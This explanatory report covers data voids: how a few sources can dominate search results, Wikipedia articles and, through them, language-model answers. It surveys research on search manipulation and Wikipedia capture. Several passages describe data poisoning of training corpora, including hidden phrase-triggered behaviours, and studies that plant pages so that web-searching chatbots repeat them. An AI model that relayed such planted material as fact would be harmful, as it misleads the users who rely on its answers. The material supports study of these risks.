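# Data voids and the control of language model answers by a few sources

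## What a data void is and how web text reaches a language model

A data void is a search query for which little or no reliable material exists, so whoever publishes on it can largely decide what people find. In early 2018, the name of Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with about 500 inhabitants, was a data void. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page was nearly bare. Most of the entries came from services such as AccuWeather, City-Data and Yellow Pages, whose software generates a page for every town in the country. The rest were a few Wikipedia entries, news stories and court records. When Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, looked at a month of Bing queries for the name, they found so few that they assumed the searches were their own. They judged that anyone who built a website about the town could get it onto that first page with a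 little search engine optimization (SEO), which means shaping pages and links so that a search engine ranks them higher.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also depend on what people have published. When little has been written about a topic, a search engine has few pages to rank, and a model may have little text to base its answers on.

### The term and its history

People competed to fill data voids before the term existed. In 2004 a company named DarkBlue offered SEO consultants prizes for getting a page to the top of Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web. Consultants filled the web with the phrase, but a blogger, Anil Dash, beat them with a single post that he had asked his readers to link to. In Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), Joshua Benton calls the contest his first encounter with a data void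 and reports that Dash's post still ranked first fifteen years later.

The contest was a game, but in 2016 two people began to notice less innocent attempts to control search results. They were Michael Golebiewski, a project manager at Bing, and danah boyd (who writes her name in lower case), a researcher at Microsoft and the institute Data & Society. According to boyd's account in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), she was reading forums whose members discussed how to beat Google by capturing terms that few people used, while Golebiewski was watching conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups refine the same techniques. New brands had long picked a unique name and claimed the search results for it, but they wanted to bring customers to one website. The people on the forums were building many pages around a term, so that a curious searcher would go from one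 to the next and find them in agreement. Golebiewski called the gap they were using a data void.

Their first report, from May 2018, defined data voids as search terms for which "the available relevant data is limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Later summaries often shorten this to queries with few or no results. The longer definition is more useful because some of the worst voids return plenty of pages, all of them bad. boyd told the newsletter Platformer, for its article *Google gives up on data voids*, that there is too little meaningful content to return "without scraping the bottom of the barrel".

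Other people found the same thing and gave it other names. According to boyd, Google preferred "information gap" because it did not want to use a term coined by a Microsoft employee. The writer Renée DiResta used "keyword void" in *Wired*. Her example, as relayed in the blog post *Google's keyword voids*, was the vitamin K injection that hospitals commonly give to newborns. Anti-vaccination groups dominated the top search results for it because most doctors had not thought to defend a routine injection online.

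Google also used separate warning banners for three kinds of poor search results, according to *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), a study led by Ronald Robertson of Stanford and Evan Williams of Carnegie Mellon. The banners appeared above results that were low-quality, low-relevance or changing quickly. The low-quality banner, which Google withdrew in 2024, began, "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search."

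Most voids do no harm, as when a search for a random string of letters returns nothing. A void becomes dangerous through a data-void exploit, in which somebody publishes material in the void for people who ask about the topic to find. The manipulator often has to get people to search for the term as well. Golebiewski and boyd describe how the owner of a new website about Harrold-Oklaunion might mention the town on talk radio, or edit a Wikipedia article to say that a public figure was born there. Curious people would then search for the town and find the site, believing that they were doing their own research.

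### Five types of void

The revised report of October 2019 sorts data voids into five types. The descriptions and examples below come from Golebiewski and boyd, though some of the examples come by way of later writers.

- Breaking news: demand for a name jumps overnight, and rumours get online before reporters do. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, posts that blamed the left-wing Antifa movement reached searchers within hours.
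- Strategic new terms: manipulators coin a phrase, build pages around it and then push it into wider use, often through the news media. Members of conspiracy forums spread "crisis actors" as a label for survivors and parents after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School.
- Outdated terms: writers abandon a term before searchers do, and whoever still publishes under it inherits the audience. Activists and institutions came to write less about "social justice", and hostile authors filled the space with "social justice warriors".
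- Fragmented concepts: different wordings for one subject lead to separate bodies of material. In the summer of 2018 "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned different sets of pages, with different politics.
- Problematic queries: the question itself has a false or hateful premise, and few reputable authors have answered it in that form. "Did the Holocaust happen?" used to bring up pages by deniers.

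The types of data void are not sharply separated. "Crisis actors", for example, was not strictly a new term. EC, Copeland and colleagues (2020) point out in *The spike and the long tail* that it already meant people who play victims in emergency drills. The best-known case, "black on white crime", was listed under problematic search terms in the 2018 report, but EC and colleagues put it among the strategic ones. Hardly anyone outside white supremacist circles made websites with that phrase, so a search for it led to white supremacist pages. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in June 2015, wrote in his manifesto that this search had changed him. The evidence for the effect is his own account, and when he made the search he was already convinced that the news media had misjudged a killing.

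Thin or lopsided material can skew an answer even when nobody exploits it. The 2018 report also had a category for such voids. Its example was an image search for "CEO", which returned mostly white men because of who held such jobs, how stock-photo agencies labelled their pictures and what searchers clicked on.

Data voids of all five types can also differ in timing. EC and colleagues plotted search interest against news coverage and Wikipedia edits, and distinguished short spikes from a long tail. In a spike, very many people search at once, but reputable coverage soon arrives and fills the void. In the long tail, few people search, and poor material can stand uncorrected for years. Golebiewski and boyd worried more about the spikes, since a void harms no one if nobody searches for it. For language models, the long tail may matter at least as much because of how text gets into them.

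### The training route

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The model learns the probabilities from a training corpus, a body of text that developers assemble before training. The corpus includes encyclopedias, books, computer code and web pages that automated crawlers copy in bulk. Developers filter out duplicates and whatever they regard as junk. For a large model, the corpus contains trillions of tokens.

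Training software then goes through the corpus passage by passage. At each position, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the software computes a penalty, −log *p*. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. Repeating these adjustments over the corpus lowers the average penalty. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers, which teaches it to answer questions rather than merely continue them.

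A trained language model generates text from its parameters and has no stored documents to consult. It completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because training on a very large number of passages adjusted its parameters to make that word likely in that context. If the corpus contains nothing relevant to a question, the model still generates token after token in the same way. Later training can teach it to respond that it lacks the information, but it may instead produce a fluent but made-up answer.

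The training route is influence on a model's answers through the text it was trained on. Text about Harrold-Oklaunion, a small settlement in Texas, makes up almost none of the training corpus, so a developer who watches the average penalty over the whole corpus would not notice whether the model had the town right. Millions of passages about Paris do little to correct an error about who founded the town, so most of the correction has to come from the few passages that mention it. A false page about the town would compete with those few passages and hardly at all with the rest of the web. The page might also have no effect, if a model has to be trained on a claim many times before it retains it. The mechanism allows both outcomes, and only tests can show which one occurs.

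Data poisoning means putting text into training data to change what the trained model does. The change may be a false answer on one subject or a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase.

### The search route

Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with an invented supplement, "Ulvexa". A parent sees somebody praise it on a forum and asks a chatbot whether it is safe for a child. The name is unlikely to occur in the training corpus, and this kind of prompt leads a model to search. The model writes one or more queries, which need not repeat the parent's words. A search service returns a list of pages, and the system ranks and selects among them, sometimes over several rounds. It then gives the model text from the chosen pages alongside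 the parent's question. The model writes its reply token by token, as before, but the retrieved text now affects the probability of every token. If the only pages about Ulvexa come from its seller, the model has little else on which to base its reply.

The search route is influence on a model's answers through pages it retrieves while answering. Guerra and colleagues distinguish four outcomes for a retrieved page. The reply may use its content without a link, cite it with a link, list the link without using the content, or leave the page out. Their study, one of several that test chatbots on planted pages, counts an exploit as successful in any of the first three cases. This standard is broad, because a bare link at the foot of an answer influences a reader less than a sentence in the answer itself.

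Guerra and colleagues also argue that a void is more dangerous in a chatbot than on a results page. A results page for Ulvexa would show a mixture of blogs and fringe forums with no health authority, which would look odd enough to warn readers. A chatbot turns the same pages into smooth paragraphs, which hides that warning sign. This argument is based on the design of the two interfaces, not on measurements of what readers do. But a chatbot can also add a warning, as Google once did with a banner.

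The two routes work at different speeds. A page can affect answers through search as soon as the search service has indexed it, and its influence ends when it drops out of the results. Text in a training corpus has no effect until developers train a model on it, which may be months later, and its influence then lasts until they retrain or replace the model. A breaking-news void therefore affects answers almost entirely through search, because newspapers will usually have covered the event by the time a new corpus includes it. A phrase that only one group has used for ten years can reach a model by both routes. Outdated terms are harder to assign to one route. Search engines favour fresh pages, which helps a newcomer who takes over an old term, while a training corpus may still contain a lot of the older writing.

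Anyone whose text can reach a model by either route is a contributor to it, whether they own a website, edit an encyclopedia or rate a chatbot's answers. Basketball and the French Revolution have so many contributors that no single one has much influence. Harrold-Oklaunion has very few, as do most small towns, minor officials, rare diseases and newly invented supplements. Can a few motivated sources determine a model's answers on a rarely discussed topic, even when they supply a negligible part of the text that reaches the model?

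## How a few pages come to dominate a search query

Search engines have the longest record of data-void exploits, and a chatbot that searches the web gets its pages from the same kind of system. A search engine copies pages (crawling), records which words they contain (indexing), finds the pages that match a query, and orders them (ranking).

### From crawling to ranking

Crawlers are programs that start from known web addresses and follow the links on each page to find more. A manipulator can usually get a new site crawled easily by submitting its address to a search engine or linking to it from another site.

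Indexing software then builds something like the index at the back of a book. It stores a list of every page that contains the word "Oklaunion", for example, with details such as whether the word is in the title. When somebody types a query, the engine looks up the lists for the words in it and keeps the pages that match well. Modern engines also add pages with related wording. This leaves millions of candidates for "basketball" but mostly software-generated pages for Harrold-Oklaunion. An accurate page that never uses the searcher's phrase may match poorly or not at all.

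Ranking software scores each candidate page. According to Golebiewski and boyd, the signals include the page's text and title, the wording of links to it, the behaviour of earlier searchers and the user's location. The score estimates whether the page will satisfy the searcher, not whether it is true. A page's position matters a great deal, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second page of results.

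Engineers can add signals of quality, but a ranking only compares candidates with one another. If a health agency's page scores 0.9 out of 1 for quality and a supplement seller's page scores 0.2, the signal pushes the seller down. If the only candidates score 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, the seller comes first, and doubling the weight of quality will not change that. The engine could refuse to show anything below a minimum score. But when the first exploits appeared, as boyd recalls in her essay for Data & Society, search engines had no message to tell users that information was lacking, and their designers wanted them to return something.

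Rare queries also leave the engine with no earlier clicks on the same words to learn from. Google says it has never seen 15% of each day's searches before. It has given that figure since 2013, down from 25% in 2007, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022). Most of these searches need not be data voids, because a misspelling or a long question about basketball can also be new.

### PageRank and Google bombs

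Google's first answer to the problem of quality was to count links. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, published the method, PageRank, in 1998, and Google's *Improving Search for the next 20 years* still calls it "the foundational technology to Search". PageRank treats a link as a recommendation, which counts for more if it comes from a page that many others recommend. In a web of *N* pages, the PageRank of page *p* is

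PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

The sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, and *L*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*. The constant *d* is usually 0.85. If a person clicked a random link with probability *d* at each step and otherwise jumped to a random page, PR(*p*) would be the share of time they spent on *p* in the long run.

Suppose the whole web consists of a town directory (D), a manipulator's site (M) and a blog (B). The directory and the manipulator's site each link only to the blog, and the blog links to both of them. Since (1 − 0.85)/3 = 0.05, the equations are

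- D = 0.05 + 0.85 × B/2
- M = 0.05 + 0.85 × B/2
- B = 0.05 + 0.85 × (D + M)

Software can start each page at 1/3 and apply the equations repeatedly until the scores stop changing, at about 0.486 for the blog and 0.257 for each of the others. If the blogger then deletes the link to the directory, the directory falls to 0.05, the manipulator's site rises to 0.464 and the blog stays where it was. The manipulator's site, which had been tied with the directory, now scores about nine times as high. The calculation doesn't take the content of the pages into account. On the real web, a single link has almost no effect on a basketball page that has thousands of them, but it can matter much more to a page about a small town, which may have hardly any.

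Ranking software also uses the clickable words of a link, the anchor text, as a clue to what the linked page is about. This made Google bombs possible, in which many people link to one page with the same words. In 2003, bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography on the White House website. The biography became Google's top result for the phrase, even though it didn't contain those words. Other bloggers retaliated by linking the same words to pages about Michael Moore and Jimmy Carter. The campaign could work because almost nobody else used those words as a link, and the same bloggers would have had little chance with "president". In January 2007, Google changed its software so that such searches mostly brought up articles about the prank.

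### What a top place costs

Everyone who wants the top place on a popular query pays for it, and Fortune (2024) put search engine optimization at $76 billion for 2023. A newcomer has to beat rivals who already have links, long pages and staff to maintain them, and who will respond if they drop in the rankings. On a rare query, the newcomer only has to outscore pages whose owners have never thought about that query. For example, City-Data does not defend its place in the results for Harrold-Oklaunion.

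The reward is also small, because few people search for the town. Commercial spammers make up for this by creating large numbers of pages aimed at rarely used queries, a practice researchers call "long-tail" spam. Someone with a political aim can instead fill a single void and then try to make the query popular.

Search companies struggle to keep optimised pages from ranking high, even on queries with plenty of honest material. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked 7,392 product queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from August 2022 to September 2023. They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results, and counted the pages with affiliate links, which earn the page's owner a commission when a reader buys something. They made the same count for ChatNoir, a research search engine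 that ranks pages by their words alone.

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam sites among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

In the large web collection that ChatNoir searches, only 2.35% of pages had affiliate links. The share in search results is higher partly because a good engine should find reviews when people ask for them, and honest reviewers also earn commissions. The spam percentages are based on few sites, only four in Google's case. The changes over time are more persuasive evidence. Several spam sites vanished after Google updated its ranking software, and affiliate pages slowly regained ground between updates. Bevendorff and colleagues pooled common and rare products in these figures, so they did not measure how much easier it is to capture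 a query about a rare product, such as an anvil.

### Three exploits

Dylann Roof, the Charleston killer, wrote that the Wikipedia article on Trayvon Martin prompted him to type "black on white crime" into Google. Martin was a Black teenager whom George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch volunteer, shot dead in Florida in 2012, and Roof wrote that he could not see what the outcry was about. The first website he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. It had page after page about killings of white people by Black people, and Roof asked how the news could ignore them.

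The US government publishes figures on the race of murder victims and offenders, so the void was in the search phrase rather than the subject. After the murders, years of news coverage of the phrase made its search results more varied. White nationalists then opened another void by moving to "white victims of crimes by blacks", which, Golebiewski and boyd report, again led searchers to racist material. In her later essay, boyd warned against blaming the search engine alone for such conversions. She thinks that the available pages, the ranking and the searcher's state of mind all matter, and that lonely or disillusioned people are easier to recruit.

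Within hours of the Sutherland Springs shooting, people on Twitter and Reddit paired the town's name, and soon the gunman's, with "Antifa". They influenced the first page of results and got "Antifa" into auto-suggest, which offers completions based on what other people have typed. Journalists started asking whether Antifa was involved. Newsweek ran the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". The results page cut the headline off after "Murders", so searchers saw the accusation without its source. Because search engines give news outlets extra weight, an article that merely reported the rumour made it more prominent.

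VICE and the fact-checking site Snopes later published denials. EC and colleagues found that corrections by the Washington Post and FactCheck.org came hours or days after searches had died down. The San Antonio Express and a few blogs had been quicker.

The term "crisis actor" took more than five years to reach a mass audience. After the Sandy Hook shooting in 2012, searches for it stayed low but steady, with small rises after later shootings at Los Angeles airport, the Pulse nightclub and Las Vegas. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, and conspiracy theorists accused a survivor, David Hogg, of being a crisis actor. He answered them in a CNN interview on the evening of February 20. Searches peaked the next morning, while Vox and USA Today were explaining why the theory was false.

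The coverage that filled the void also led people to search for the term. EC and colleagues judge that anyone who searched at the peak would almost certainly have found articles debunking the theory, and they suspect that it did more harm in the quiet years before, when nobody corrected it. This is partly guesswork. Records of what searchers saw are not public, so the researchers had to infer it from the dates of articles.

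### Getting people to ask

A data-void exploit fails if nobody types the query. In 2017 the sociologist Francesca Tripodi spent time with two Republican groups in Virginia, one for women and one for college students, whose members typed such queries unprompted. *Searching for Alternative Facts* describes how they read the Constitution and presidential speeches as closely as they had learned to read the Bible, then compared them with the news, a practice Tripodi calls "scriptural inference". They distrusted the mainstream media but considered Google neutral, so they checked news stories by typing exact phrases into it.

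One student told Tripodi that Google "works as a fact checker", according to Nieman Lab. He would open a few of the top sites and see what they had in common. This method is sensible if the sites are independent, but in a data void the top pages may all repeat one source, so their agreement is weak evidence. A woman Tripodi calls Sarah admitted that her searches rarely turned up another point of view.

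The phrases often came from partisan media. When Tripodi typed "Russia collusion", Google's first suggestion for the next word was "delusion". In an article summarised in the Benton Institute's *How ‘Googling it’ can send conservatives down secret rabbit holes*, she pointed out that the television host Tucker Carlson had used "collusion delusion" and that nobody in the mainstream media had. In her slides, *WiDS Responsible Machine Learning*, Tripodi (2021) calls the deliberate creation of such phrases "keyword curation". When a broadcaster repeats an odd phrase, an audience that prides itself on doing its own research doesn't need to be told to look it up.

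Tripodi studied two groups in one state, so we cannot infer from her work how common the habit is or whether it is more common among conservatives than among other people. She also did not measure whether the searches changed anyone's mind.

### What searching does to belief

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested how searching online affects belief in false news in five experiments with Americans. In the first, they showed 3,006 people popular news articles within 48 hours of publication. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles at the same time, and an article counted as false if that was their most common verdict. Encouraging a randomly chosen group to search online before rating each article raised the probability that they rated a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points,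 a relative increase of 19%.

In the next three experiments, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. Belief in false articles rose by 7.1 points when the articles were new and by 6.6 points when other people rated the same articles three to six months later, so the effect persisted after fact-checkers had had time to respond. For articles about COVID-19, the rise was 6.7 points. In the experiment with new articles, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed to false. Some of the change in these three experiments could have come from being asked again, because no group rated an article twice without searching. The first and fifth experiments avoid this problem by comparing searchers with a separate control group.

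The fifth experiment also recorded what people saw. Its 1,677 participants installed a browser plug-in. Those who searched had to use Google, and the plug-in collected their top ten results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. The rise was concentrated among people who got at least 10% of their results from news sites that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, considered unreliable. People whose results came only from very reliable news sites were no more likely to believe the article than people who had not searched. But the researchers did not assign results at random, so people who got unreliable results may have differed in other ways from people who got reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues therefore do not claim that the unreliable results caused the rise in belief.

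The wording of the query strongly affected the results. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. Excluding the article itself from the results lowered these figures to 57% and 18%. One of the articles claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches for "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that contained "famine" without "engineered" never did. As with Roof's query, there was plenty of coverage of the subject but little that used the phrase.

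Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, especially those from lesser outlets. Part of the effect may therefore be that any story seems more credible once a second page repeats it. Searching does not always raise belief in falsehoods. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos' content at 2.2 on average before an internet search and 1.9 after it. The subject cannot fully explain why the studies' results differ, since one of the experiments by Aslett and colleagues was also about COVID-19. People in the two studies may have found pages of different quality, which would fit the results from the browser plug-in.

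### Competing to fill a void

If search results can change what people believe, it matters how quickly somebody can get better pages into a void. *Data Void Exploits* (Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) traced how the void around the name "Nellie Ohr", also an example in Tripodi's slides, developed. Ohr was a little-known woman whose husband worked at the US Justice Department. From mid-2017, opponents of the investigation into Donald Trump's links with Russia built a conspiracy theory around her. Followers of QAnon, a far-right conspiracy movement, spread it on Reddit and Twitter, and in 2018 large conservative outlets took it up.

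Mannino and colleagues ran date-limited Google searches to estimate the top 50 results for each month. A language model sorted the pages by whether they pushed the theory, debunked it or were irrelevant, and the researchers checked the labels. They then scored each side by adding up 1/rank for its pages. The first two places score 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, whereas the ten places from 41 to 50 score only about 0.22 together.

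Pages promoting the theory filled the void first. Debunking pages followed, and the two groups alternated in the lead until the ranking settled after about two years. Debunking pages did best when searches peaked and the New York Times and other large outlets covered the story. This reconstruction is approximate because some pages have no date and others have changed since.

The researchers also simulated the contest as a game between a "disinformer" and a "mitigator". Each has a fixed stock of pages and can publish one per turn. If *U*ₜ is the set of published pages after turn *t*, and *x*_d and *x*_m are the two players' new pages, then

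*U*ₜ = *U*ₜ₋₁ ∪ {*x*_d, *x*_m}

After every turn, the simulation ranks the pages again, and the player whose pages rank higher is winning. Influential pages cost more to use. A player can publish pages at random, publish the most relevant and influential ones first ("greedy"), or also take each page's cost into account. The web version uses Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for the web.

Strategy mattered most in the early turns, when an aggressive mitigator did better than one that published at random 95% of the time. This supports answering early with the strongest pages available, although they are also the most expensive. But the simulated mitigator starts with finished pages and a known set of keywords to defend, which reporters lacked in the first hours after the Sutherland Springs shooting.

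## How a few editors come to control an encyclopedia article

Wikipedia normally has one article on each subject in each language. Anyone can answer a misleading web page by publishing another one, but everyone who wants to change Wikipedia's coverage of a subject has to edit the same article, and readers see whichever version survives. According to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), Wikipedia is one of the top sources in Google's search results, and developers use it to train language models.

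### How editors settle an article

On most articles, anyone can change the text, and readers see the new version at once. The software keeps all the earlier versions, so anyone else can undo the change in seconds. Nobody owns an article. DW explains that editors must write neutrally and rely on reputable sources that others can check. They argue over changes on the article's "talk page" and try to reach consensus, which in practice means agreement among the editors who join the discussion.

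Editors can put an article on a watchlist, which shows them its recent changes. Other volunteers patrol a feed of new edits to the whole site. If a dispute drags on, administrators can lock the article or block accounts. Administrators are volunteers too, and on most large editions other editors elect them. English Wikipedia also has an Arbitration Committee for its worst conflicts. Each language edition makes and enforces its own rules, while a few volunteers called stewards have powers across all of them.

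How easily a few editors can control an article depends on how many other people watch it. Suppose each watcher has a 10% chance of properly checking a given edit, independently of the others. With *n* watchers, the chance that nobody checks it is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 1 in 38,000 for 100 watchers and 73% for three. The 10% is made up, and real watchers are not independent, since they tend to trust the same familiar accounts. Still, an article with three watchers is clearly much easier to tamper with than one with a hundred.

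Disputes also end differently when an article has few editors. English Wikipedia limits how often one editor can undo other people's changes to an article in a day, so two allies can undo changes twice as often as a lone opponent. Other editors would soon join a dispute over the article about basketball, but on the article about a minor official the pair may win, and the talk page will show a two-to-one majority for their version. The sourcing rule does not help much if the only other editor cannot get hold of the book cited in the footnote. Administrators may never hear of the dispute unless somebody complains.

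*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) quotes a volunteer who had worked against climate change denial in many language editions. The volunteer thought Wikipedia had very good mechanisms against disinformation, but "all of those mechanisms require editors, and a lot of them". Small editions and the less visible articles on English Wikipedia lack those editors. Protecting an article can also take far more work than damaging it, and most volunteers would rather write articles than police them.

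### Authors whom nobody checked

In 2022, a Chinese novelist named Yifan came across a Chinese Wikipedia article about a great silver mine at Kashin in medieval Russia. Kashin is a real town, but it never had such a mine. According to Sixth Tone, Yifan found hundreds of related articles about the battles, aristocrats and engineers of the period. When he tried to learn more, he noticed that the Russian versions were shorter or did not exist. A footnote to a passage on medieval mining methods cited an academic paper about automated mining in the twenty-first century.

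The author, who used the name Zhemao, had posed as a scholar of Russian history. Literary Hub's *A “Chinese Borges” wrote millions of words of fake Russian history* reports that she later apologised and described herself as a housewife with a high school degree. She had written millions of words over more than a decade and used four extra accounts to feign support for her work. Mezha, citing Vice, reports that she wrote 206 articles since 2019 alone.

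Zhemao started by making up details to fill gaps in her translations, then wrote more articles to support what she had made up. A suspicious reader who followed the links from one article would find others that agreed with it, as can happen in a data void. Her footnotes also looked right. To catch her, somebody had to know the history of medieval Tver or look up the references, and for years nobody who could seems to have tried.

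Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied hoax articles on English Wikipedia in *Disinformation on the Web* and found that editors caught most of them quickly, before they had much effect. A few survived for a long time and were cited elsewhere on the web. Researchers can only study hoaxes that have been found, so these results may make Wikipedia's defences look better than they are. For example, a study of known hoaxes that ended in 2021 would have missed Zhemao's.

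The Wikipedia articles about David Woodard, a relatively obscure American artist and musician, had a real subject but hardly any independent editors. In late 2024, Woodard's article became the one with the most language versions, ahead of those on the United States and Wikipedia itself. *The article in the most languages* (Grnrchst, 2025), a volunteer editor's report for The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, traced the origins of all 335 versions. Established editors acting on their own initiative wrote only six.

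An account named Swmmng created articles about Woodard in at least 92 languages between August 2017 and March 2019, about one every six days. Most were only a few lines long. Grnrchst concluded that they were probably machine translations, because almost no one could write in that many languages. Users without accounts added more articles. On 11 March 2019 another editor asked Swmmng about the articles, and new ones almost stopped appearing.

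A more careful campaign began in December 2021. Over the next three and a half years, 183 accounts each created one article about Woodard in a different edition. An account would make dozens of minor edits to unrelated pages, publish the article, make a dozen or so more minor edits and then stop editing. To the regular editors of any one edition, this looked like a newcomer with an interest in an American artist. Only someone who compared many editions could see the pattern, and few people had reason to do that.

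The network also put Woodard's name into at least 93 other articles on English Wikipedia, including those on pliers and the brown pelican. Even small distortions in the English article about Woodard spread to its translations. For example, the San Francisco news site SFGate published a story about his trip to a Paraguayan settlement founded by German white supremacists. Somebody removed the words "Pure Aryan" from the story's title in the English article's references, and they were missing from every translation too.

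Editors of some editions resisted. Italian editors noticed that their article had appeared in an irregular way, deleted it, and kept it deleted when an account tried to recreate it. A Polish editor moved one of Swmmng's articles to a draft page because it was gibberish, but within a week another account had put an article back.

Grnrchst came to believe that Woodard or someone close to him ran the network. A later investigation on Wikipedia confirmed that the accounts were connected. The claim about who controlled them is weaker because it rests on circumstantial evidence, such as photographs, locations and shared interests. Stewards deleted 235 of the articles after seeing a preliminary report, and editors of the remaining editions then decided what to do with theirs. A month after Grnrchst published the full report in June 2025, 20 articles were left. It had taken a decade for anyone to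 see the whole campaign.

### Small editions and machine translation

The Woodard campaign reached Wikipedias with hardly any regular editors, including the one in Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia. A user there told Grnrchst they had felt "hope and joy" that the small community had gained another native editor, but then found out that the account existed to promote Woodard.

An unchecked author may also mean well. In 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia. Many of the articles were English sentences with Scots-looking words put in. The teenager had started as a child and thought he was helping. Too few fluent speakers edited the site to stop him early, and readers could mistake his inventions for real Scots.

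Machine translation lets one person do the same in dozens of languages without knowing any of them. Jacob Judah reported in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, often with translation software. The volunteer who had taken it over eventually asked for it to be closed. Judah also found uncorrected machine translations in several African languages. Wikipedia may be one of the largest collections of text in such a language, so its errors can end up in the training data of later translation programs.

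In these editions, the data void includes the language itself. A learner of Greenlandic may have little else online to compare an article with, whereas an English reader who doubts an article about a small town can at least tell whether it is in proper English.

### Administrators who took over an edition

Croatian Wikipedia had many more editors than these small editions, about 180 active in an average month, but a small group of administrators controlled it between 2011 and 2020 and filled it with far-right views. The best-known example is its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War and massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. English, German, French and Spanish editors described Jasenovac as a concentration and extermination camp, but from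 2017 to 2020 Croatian editors described it as a "collection and labor camp". They also gave the low death tolls of known deniers the same weight as the figures of professional historians.

In a 2021 assessment, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, called the takeover "project capture". It believed that the group consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The Foundation partly blamed the decision in the early 2000s to have separate editions for Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian, which are closely related standard varieties of one language. A fourth edition, Serbo-Croatian, serves speakers of all three. The Foundation argued that national editions were an easier target for nationalists.

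But the Serbian and Bosnian editions came out of the same split, and nobody has documented a similar takeover of either. To find out what had gone differently, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022, including five Croatian and four Serbian editors. They also compared the sizes of the four editions. The editor and reader figures are monthly averages since 2016, with readers estimated from the number of devices that visited.

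| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Readers' devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

A shortage of editors does not fully explain capture, because the Serbo-Croatian and Bosnian editions had fewer editors than the Croatian one and were not captured. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that they were not worth capturing. The Bosnian edition had a small audience, and the Serbo-Croatian one attracted people who were tired of national quarrels. One interviewee called it a place for "outcasts". A nationalist could reach many more sympathetic readers through the Croatian or Serbian edition.

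Interviewees attributed the difference between the two editions to how their early leaders shared power. A Wikipedia edition has "bureaucrats", who can appoint administrators, and "checkusers", who can see internet addresses and other technical data that help show when one person is running several accounts. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled making anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This produced a large and politically mixed leadership. Another editor estimated that it was about half liberal and half right-wing, so neither camp could quietly take control.

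The founders of Croatian Wikipedia became much less active between 2005 and 2007. For a time, one member of the next generation was practically the only active bureaucrat. A second leading administrator built a personal following and moved decisions to private channels on Discord and Telegram. According to a steward, he installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated data to try to clear him. Members of the group also used fake accounts to win administrator elections, and by then the people responsible for catching such accounts were part of the group.

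Written rules could have stopped some of this. On Serbian Wikipedia, only people whose accounts were at least three months old and had enough recent edits could vote for administrators, and the community had a procedure for removing an administrator who abused the position. As late as June 2021, Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators described no such procedure. Croatian Wikipedia also had no formal blocking policy, so administrators could block critics largely at will. They blocked one editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor's additions on gay and transgender subjects were repeatedly removed on grounds of language or style.

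In the watchlist calculation, each extra watcher makes a bad edit less likely to survive. On a captured edition, administrators can block the extra watchers, and others leave because the site is hostile. The capture may therefore explain part of the difference in editor numbers between Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia. Serbian also has more native speakers, roughly 7.3 million against 4.9 million, so its edition would probably have been larger anyway.

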